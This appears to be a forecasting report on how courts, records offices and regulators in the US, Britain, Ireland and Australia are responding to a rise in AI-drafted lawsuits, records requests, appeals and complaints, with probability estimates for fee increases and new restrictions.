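Americans have had a statutory right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789. A federal court can't refuse a case because it is busy, and only Congress can add permanent judgeships. Judges must interpret complaints generously when the filer has no lawyer, so a badly written complaint can take them longer than one a lawyer wrote.

A limit on filings per person would do little even if it were lawful. In *The New Pro Se*, 79.4% of complaints with signs of AI drafting came from plaintiffs who had not appeared before in the sample, compared with 70.2% of other complaints. Courts have four main tools instead.

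| Tool | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filing fee | Congress and the judiciary's policy body | More than a third of self-represented plaintiffs get a waiver |
| Sanctions | The judge in the case | The judge has to read the filing first |
| Order against a repeat filer | The court that received the filings | Most new filers have no record |
| Certification of AI-assisted text | Each court, or a national rule | Targets errors, not volume |

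Some courts prefer sanctions to new rules. According to Baker Botts, the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, does not plan any AI-specific orders, but lawyers who cite invented cases there should expect punishment.

Courts can severely restrict one person's filings. Hill (2026) reports in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* that on 18 November 2026 a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing papers in his own case without a lawyer, after he had allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated. Such an order stops a heavy filer with little effect on anyone else, but a court can justify it only after the person has already filed excessively.

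Rules requiring filers to check AI-generated content are spreading among courts. The federal court for eastern Texas first applied such a rule to people without lawyers, then planned to extend it to all litigants because it was seeing more unchecked filings, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. A committee that advises Pennsylvania's supreme court is considering verification rules to keep fabricated material out of filings (Couloumbis 2026, *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*). These rules do not limit how many papers a person can file.

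### Will the federal filing fee rise?

The fee for starting a civil case in a US district court is now $411. Congress sets $350 of this (U.S. Code, *28 U.S.C. § 1914*). The Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, sets the rest, which rose from $55 to $61 on 1 December 2026 (Judicial Conference, *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules*). *Judiciary Voted in March to Increase Filing Fees* (2026), by the advocacy group Fix the Court, had said the total would stay at $405, but the official schedule includes the increase.

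This question resolves yes if, on 31 December 2028, someone without a waiver has to pay more than $411 to start an ordinary civil case. The Judicial Conference's *Inflationary Increases in Miscellaneous Fee Schedules* (2020) and the District of New Mexico's *Miscellaneous Fee Schedule Change Effective December 1, 2023* (2023) record that the Conference's last three inflation increases took effect in December 2020, December 2023 and December 2026. On that schedule, the next is due in December 2029, a year after the question closes. An early increase is unlikely, at perhaps 3%. Ignoring the schedule and assuming a constant rate of one increase every 36 months would give a 50% chance of another within 25 months.

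Congress last raised its part in 2006, and about ten 25-month periods have passed since then without an increase. Adding one imagined period with an increase and one without gives a chance of 1 in 12, or 8%. The two routes together give a forecast of 11%.

The judiciary has a financial reason to want more fee revenue, because filing fees provide most of the money it receives outside its congressional funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judiciary Budget Request for FY2027* (2026). But raising the fee would be a crude way to reduce filings. A plaintiff with a 23% chance of settling for $3,000 has an expected benefit of $690, which justifies a fee of $411 but not one of $811. Someone poor enough for a waiver would file either way, so the higher fee would mainly exclude people just above the waiver line.

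The fee for an appeal rose more, from $600 to $665, and Fix the Court estimates that 15,000 to 20,000 filers a year will pay it. This increase was also an inflation adjustment, so it isn't evidence that judges are using fees to reduce AI-assisted filings.

### Will a national rule target AI-assisted filings?

This question resolves yes if, on 31 December 2028, a federal law or a rule for all federal trial or appeals courts requires filers to disclose, certify or limit their use of AI in court papers. Local rules don't count, because some already impose such requirements. Rules about AI-generated evidence don't count either.

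This forecast depends mostly on the federal rulemaking calendar. After public comment, a proposed national rule goes in turn to an advisory committee, a standing committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress. New rules take effect on 1 December. The proposals in U.S. Courts' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), which came out for comment that August, can take effect in December 2028 at the earliest. A proposal that first goes out for comment in 2027 normally could not take effect before December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) gives a similar timetable for a proposed rule on AI-generated evidence. In May, that rule was more than three years from taking effect, even if work on it resumed.

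In late May, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, asked the rules committee for a national certification like one Florida's supreme court had adopted (Barksdale 2026, *Rules Suggestion*). Her request probably came too late for the August drafts, and nothing reported about them suggests that they include a certification. By November, officials were close to shelving the judiciary's wider effort to write AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

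The judges are moving faster on making filing easier. In 2026 the standing committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on draft rules for electronic filing by people without lawyers (U.S. Courts, 2026). The project began with complaints that many courts still made these people file on paper. If the rules take effect in December 2028, filing will become even easier just as this question closes.

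That leaves an act of Congress. The chance that Congress would pass the bill on verifying public commenters by the end of 2027 was 3%, and a period almost twice as long raises that to about 6%. No bill on AI in court filings seems to have got as far as that one, so the odds should be a quarter as high, which gives 1.6%. Allowing for a faster route through the committees raises the forecast to 2%. If the Supreme Court has sent Congress no rule on AI filings by 1 May 2028, the deadline for rules taking effect that December, the forecast should fall below 1%.

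## Forecasts for records requests and complaints

A records office usually has to do much of the work on a request before closing it, whereas a judge can dismiss a weak claim early. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for a record without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to find the record, check it against nine exemptions and reply. If it refuses or stays silent, the requester can appeal and then sue.

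A records request takes the sender only an email, and AI has reduced even that work to almost nothing. The office still has nearly all of its work to do: searching several systems, reading every page, blacking out names and explaining each redaction. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), agencies spent $661.4 million on FOIA work in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and collected $2.5 million in fees. They processed 1,635,055 requests, so the average request cost them about $400 and brought in about $1.50. Costs range from far less than $400 for a veteran's service file to far more for a search of five years of emails.

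### How much of the surge is AI

| Fiscal year | Requests received | Growth | Full-time FOIA staff | Overdue requests at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928,353 | 11% | 5,268 | 206,720 |
| 2023 | 1,199,699 | 29% | 4,944 | 200,843 |
| 2024 | 1,501,432 | 25% | 5,628 | 267,056 |
| 2025 | 1,707,197 | 14% | 4,823 | 339,671 |

The 2025 total is a record, but growth had slowed by then. DHS received 60% of the requests and accounted for just over half of the latest rise. Many of its requesters are immigrants and lawyers seeking case files, and immigration enforcement is a likelier reason for those requests than AI. But requests to all other agencies combined grew faster, by about 17%, compared with 12% at DHS.

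Staff cuts account for much of the backlog. Each full-time employee processed about 339 requests in 2025, up from 266 the year before. If agencies had kept their 2024 staff and everyone had worked at the 2025 pace, they could have processed 1.9 million requests, more than they received. That estimate is generous because some employees were working unpaid hours to keep up. The Department of Education lost 54% of its FOIA staff, according to the FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026). It took 171 days on average to process simple requests, the lawyer Adam Marshall notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*.

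The best-known estimate of AI use comes from the same department. David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, concluded that AI had written some or all of at least 29% of the requests the department received in July 2026, up from almost none before 2025, Newsroom America reports. At 29%, AI could have raised the number of requests by anywhere from nothing, if everyone who used it would have asked anyway, to 41% (0.29 ÷ 0.71), if none of them would have. The estimate covers only one department in one month.

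Federal records staff gave lower figures early in 2026. Of the 193 people who answered the FOIA Advisory Committee's survey, 46% said they had received AI-generated requests and 50% did not know. Among those who had, 58% estimated that these made up 10% or less of their requests. Most identified them by odd wording or by 50 to 100 requests arriving within minutes, though a simple script could also send requests that fast. Staff probably miss well-edited requests, so their figures are more likely too low than too high.

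Britain has better evidence on the length of requests. foimonkey's *The impact of AI on UK FOI requests* describes how the service manager of WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that passes requests to public bodies, trained a detector of AI-written text and ran it on more than a million requests. It classed 99.9% of the 770,000 requests from before ChatGPT as human-written, so false positives can't explain the steep rise in flagged requests since then. The flagged requests averaged 249 words, compared with 135 for requests from before ChatGPT. They also tended to ask for five years of data, where foimonkey would expect a person to ask for one to three. The longer period matters more to an office than the extra words, because staff may have to search several times as many records.

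Appeals are growing faster than requests. Federal agencies received 32,059 appeals in 2025, up 59%, and overdue appeals more than doubled to 11,652. Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records expects about 6,000 appeals this year, twice the number in 2021. In July 2026, a Virginia official told a state subcommittee that lawsuits to force agencies to answer requests had been almost unknown until AI tools spread, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia Reports Spike in FOIA Mandamus Cases Linked to AI Requests* (2026). That account relies on one person's memory and includes no counts. AI makes appeals easy to write, but slower offices also give people more reasons to appeal, and these figures don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

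### Companies that send requests in bulk

Much of the growth at local offices comes from companies, such as SmartProcure and Pursuit, that collect purchasing records and sell them as sales leads. A larger company, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 requests a day, according to Newsroom America. At that rate it would send 3.65 million a year, more than twice what the whole federal government receives.

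That averages about 40 requests a year for each of the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, so even NationGraph could stay under a cap of one a week at any one office. Some heavy senders have political aims instead, and CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* names Metric Media, a network of local news sites, as one of them.

Fees make more sense for the companies than for individuals. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State, estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of what commercial requests cost them. If every office charged $25 an hour and a typical request took two hours, Pursuit would owe $9 million a year. That is a large sum for a company that has raised $25.5 million, so Pursuit would probably request much less. A resident with one question would owe $50 and might give up.

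| Measure | Companies that send in bulk | People who draft with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly fee for commercial use | Suits them, because they profit from the records | No effect, if the office can tell who is commercial |
| Fee for everyone | Reduces volume | Turns away people with little money |
| Captcha | A nuisance, since staff or newer software can get past it | No effect on pasted text, but may block a personal AI agent |
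| Word limit on a form | Little effect, since a request for purchase orders is short | Reduces reading, but a short request can still be very broad |
| Publishing records in advance | Removes the reason to ask | Helps only with common questions |

Kwoka favours the last measure. It works unusually well here because the companies want the same few kinds of record from every office, so one upload can answer all their requests. But it takes staff time at the start, which a clerk like Panton's may not have.

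### New limits in four US states

The oldest of these limits is a 2017 Washington State rule that lets agencies refuse bursts of bot requests. *RCW 42.56.080* defines a bot request as one that an agency reasonably believes a program or script generated automatically. The rule applies only when several requests arrive within 24 hours, so it doesn't affect a company that writes to each town once a month.

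A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly (2025) would have treated any request that an office reasonably believed was drafted with AI as an "automated request". The law that took effect on 1 January 2026 is much narrower, and Illinois Lawyer Now's *Governor Signs Bill Amending OMA and FOIA* (2025) lists it among several minor changes. If an office reasonably believes that no person sent a request, it has five business days from receipt to ask the sender to confirm that they are a person. The office's deadline for responding to the request pauses while it waits, and it can refuse the request after 30 days without an answer. The office may not ask for identifying information, according to Franczek's *New Changes to Public Transparency Laws Set to Take Effect*.

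A requirement to confirm each request by reply is clever because the burden grows with the number of requests. A reply takes one person a minute, but at that rate a company that had to confirm 10,000 requests a day would need about 21 full-time staff. However, software that can write the request can also write a reply claiming to be a person.

Indiana went further. The state's Indiana Office of the Public Access Counselor's *Overview of Changes to the Access to Public Records Act (APRA)* explains that since 1 July 2026 agencies have been able to:

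- run an online portal with a captcha and a check on the requester's address
- answer residents first and delay out-of-state and automated requests
- charge for out-of-state and automated requests, up to 25 cents a page or $25 an hour of staff time
- refuse requests that they suspect of data scraping, phishing or endangering their computer systems

An agency can't refuse a request only because it seems automated, but it may be able to refuse the same request by calling it data scraping. The law defines data scraping as using an automated system to extract data from websites and other online sources, which is a poor fit for an email asking a clerk for documents. The counselor's list of warning signs includes requests for a spreadsheet of every purchase since 2021 and for court dockets in a format that software can read. Companies send requests like these, but so do reporters and academics.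 An agency that refuses one has to notify the counselor within seven days, so the state will at least have a count of refusals.

The law passed both chambers without a vote against it. County officials said in spring 2026 that bulk requests had been growing for two years, according to WBOI's *New public records access bill prioritizes human over AI requests* (2026). The second lag is therefore a little over two years, typical of the slower group in the lag estimates.

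California passed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026. It provides that an AI system is not a "person" or a "member of the public" under the state's records law and several others (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own requests if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also bans using AI to pretend that a human made a submission. Corporations remain persons, so it is unclear how far the law restricts a company whose software sends the requests. Lawmakers acted partly because they expected a surge, and cited automated planning objections in the UK as a warning.

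Earlier versions of the other law, AB 1821, would have let agencies charge more for commercial requests and take requesters to court for "malicious intent", according to the Brechner Center's *California extends time to respond to requests* (2026). One advocate called the proposal a "virtual horror show" in LAist's *This lawmaker's proposal could make California 'the most secretive state'* (2026). Lawmakers dropped both measures after a campaign by the First Amendment Coalition. The version in CalMatters' *AB 1821* (2026) only extends the deadline from 10 days to 10 business days, with up to 14 more in unusual circumstances.

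In both Illinois and California, the first draft was a poor predictor of the law that passed. Forecasters should expect the refusal and fee provisions in an alarming records bill to shrink, and should check the final text before counting the bill.

### Britain, Ireland and Australia

The British regulator, the ICO, thinks existing law is enough. Its October 2026 guidance tells public bodies that a request written by AI can be valid even if it cites rulings that don't exist. They can already refuse a request that exceeds the cost limit, and they can refuse requests as vexatious when a group uses AI to send many related ones as part of a campaign. The ICO also offers wording for their websites that asks people to check what a chatbot has written.

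Britain can rely on guidance partly because its law already has tools that other countries lack. Requesters have to give a real name, and offices can refuse requests that would cost too much to answer. The cost limit, set in 2004, is £600 for central government and £450 for other bodies. Staff time is valued at £25 an hour, so the limit allows 24 hours of work in central government and 18 hours elsewhere. This helps offices refuse the long, broad requests that chatbots tend to produce.

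Australia tried to add similar tools in its 2025 bill. Besides the application fee, the bill would have ended anonymous requests and let agencies refuse requests that would take more than 40 hours of work, a more generous limit than Britain's. The whole bill lapsed when the government gave up on finding Senate votes. A bill with only the 40-hour limit might have had a better chance, since it would not have affected people with simple questions.

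In April 2026, Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which hears appeals when public bodies refuse to release environmental information, decided on its own to stop accepting appeals by email. People now have to use its web form or the post. Internal messages published in TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) show that staff wanted to cut down on long AI-written appeals, and one said that the form limited the word count. Another worried about accessibility and suggested only encouraging people to use the form, because of the office's duties under equality law. A third doubted the change would help, since people can paste AI text into a form.

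One official said the office had not seen many such appeals but had "no doubt they are coming". Like California's lawmakers, the office acted before a full surge. A forecast based on how long institutions took to respond in the past would miss such early action. The office already charged €50 per appeal, which may well keep the number of appeals down but did nothing to limit their length. The office says it is satisfied that the process remains accessible and that its access officer will help anyone with a disability. But that help only reaches people who know to ask for it, and nobody has counted those who gave up.

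### Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a US agency that takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit reporting companies. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports that complaints had risen fivefold by September 2026. It credits the researcher Chris Schmitz with finding that ordinary people using AI drove the rise, not fraud.

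Chen doesn't say when the rise in complaints began, so the growth rate is uncertain. If it began with ChatGPT's release, complaints grew about 52% a year, and an office with 1.5 times the capacity it needed would have been overloaded within a year. If the rise took only two years, complaints more than doubled each year. The cause is also less certain than the report suggests, because credit repair firms, which charge people to dispute entries on their credit reports, were filing complaints for clients long before chatbots. Counting complaints per sender, or near-identical texts, would help show how many came from such firms.

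The CFPB sends most complaints to the company concerned rather than deciding them itself. The company generally has 15 days to respond, so much of the extra work falls on companies, as it does on insurers in the medical billing scheme. The CFPB controls its complaint form and could change it without a new law. Its legal duty to handle complaints makes it unlikely to stop accepting them, and a fee would defeat the purpose of a free service. The most likely restriction is an extra step on the form, such as requiring people to complain to the company first or to state whether a paid representative is filing for them. Having to complain to the company first would delay everyone, including people with urgent problems, while the question about representatives is aimed at those who file many complaints.

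### Will Australia enact an application fee?

This question resolves yes if, on 31 December 2027, federal law requires people to pay a fee when they apply for documents under the Freedom of Information Act 1982. The same rules as before apply to borderline cases.

The starting estimate for a body that needs a rule or law is 10% over 13 months, or odds of 1 to 9. Two things lower it:

- The opposition, the Greens and key independents were all against the last bill. An ordinary election can't change most of the Senate in time, because state senators elected in 2027 would not take their seats until July 2028. That halves the odds.
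- The 10% covers restrictions of any kind, and a fee is the part that lawmakers are most likely to drop in a compromise, as California's did. That halves them again.

The odds fall to 1 to 36, so the forecast is 3%. The government says it is still committed to the reform, but that doesn't give it any more votes. Ministers could try a regulation instead, but the Senate could strike it down. If the Coalition or the Greens publicly agreed to support a fee, the forecast should rise to about 40%, but no higher without a start date, because a law passed late in 2027 might not take effect until 2028.

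### Will three more US states let offices refuse automated requests?

This question resolves yes if at least three more states enact laws between 5 December 2026 and 31 December 2027 that expressly let agencies refuse a records request because software generated or sent it, because it is part of a bulk mailing, or because the sender won't confirm being a person. Washington, Illinois and Indiana already have such laws. California's SB 1159 doesn't count, because it removes AI systems' standing without mentioning refusal. Laws are counted by signing date rather than start date, because many state laws take effect on 1 January and would miss the deadline by a day.

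Two states, Illinois and Indiana, adopted such laws in roughly the past year. Four legislatures that did not meet in regular session in 2026, including Texas, will meet in 2027, which raises the expected number to 2 × 50/46 = 2.17. If laws arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least three when the expected number is m is:

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

With m = 2.17, that gives 37%.

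The estimates for single legislatures give a similar answer. If each of the other 47 states has a 10% chance of adopting some restriction, the expected number is 4.7. If half of those laws let agencies refuse requests, m is 2.35 and the chance is 42%. Some of those states may not have a surge yet, which would lower that chance. But legislatures copy one another, and Indiana's unanimous votes suggest such laws can be easy to pass. The forecast is 40%.

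The best early sign will be the number of bills that have passed one chamber by April 2027. Five or more would justify raising the forecast to about 60%, and none would justify cutting it to 10%. Indiana's first annual count of suspected automated requests is due on 30 June 2027, after most legislatures have finished for the year, so it will matter more for 2028.

### Will Britain introduce a charge?

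This question resolves yes if, on 31 December 2027, public bodies can charge people simply for making a request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Existing charges for copying and postage don't count.

People have been able to use the Act since January 2005, and about 20 periods of 13 months have passed without such a charge. Adding one imagined period with a new charge and one without gives a starting estimate of 1 in 22, or about 5%. An independent commission considered request fees and rejected them in 2016, and the ICO's new guidance gives ministers little reason to reopen the question. Halving the odds for these reasons gives a forecast of 2%.

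Ministers set the rules on charges by regulation, so they could change them without a new Act. A formal consultation on fees should raise the forecast to about 15%. Ministers are more likely to tighten the system by lowering the cost limit, which would let offices refuse more of the time-consuming requests without charging anyone. This would mainly shut out people whose questions need a lot of searching, such as reporters and campaigners.
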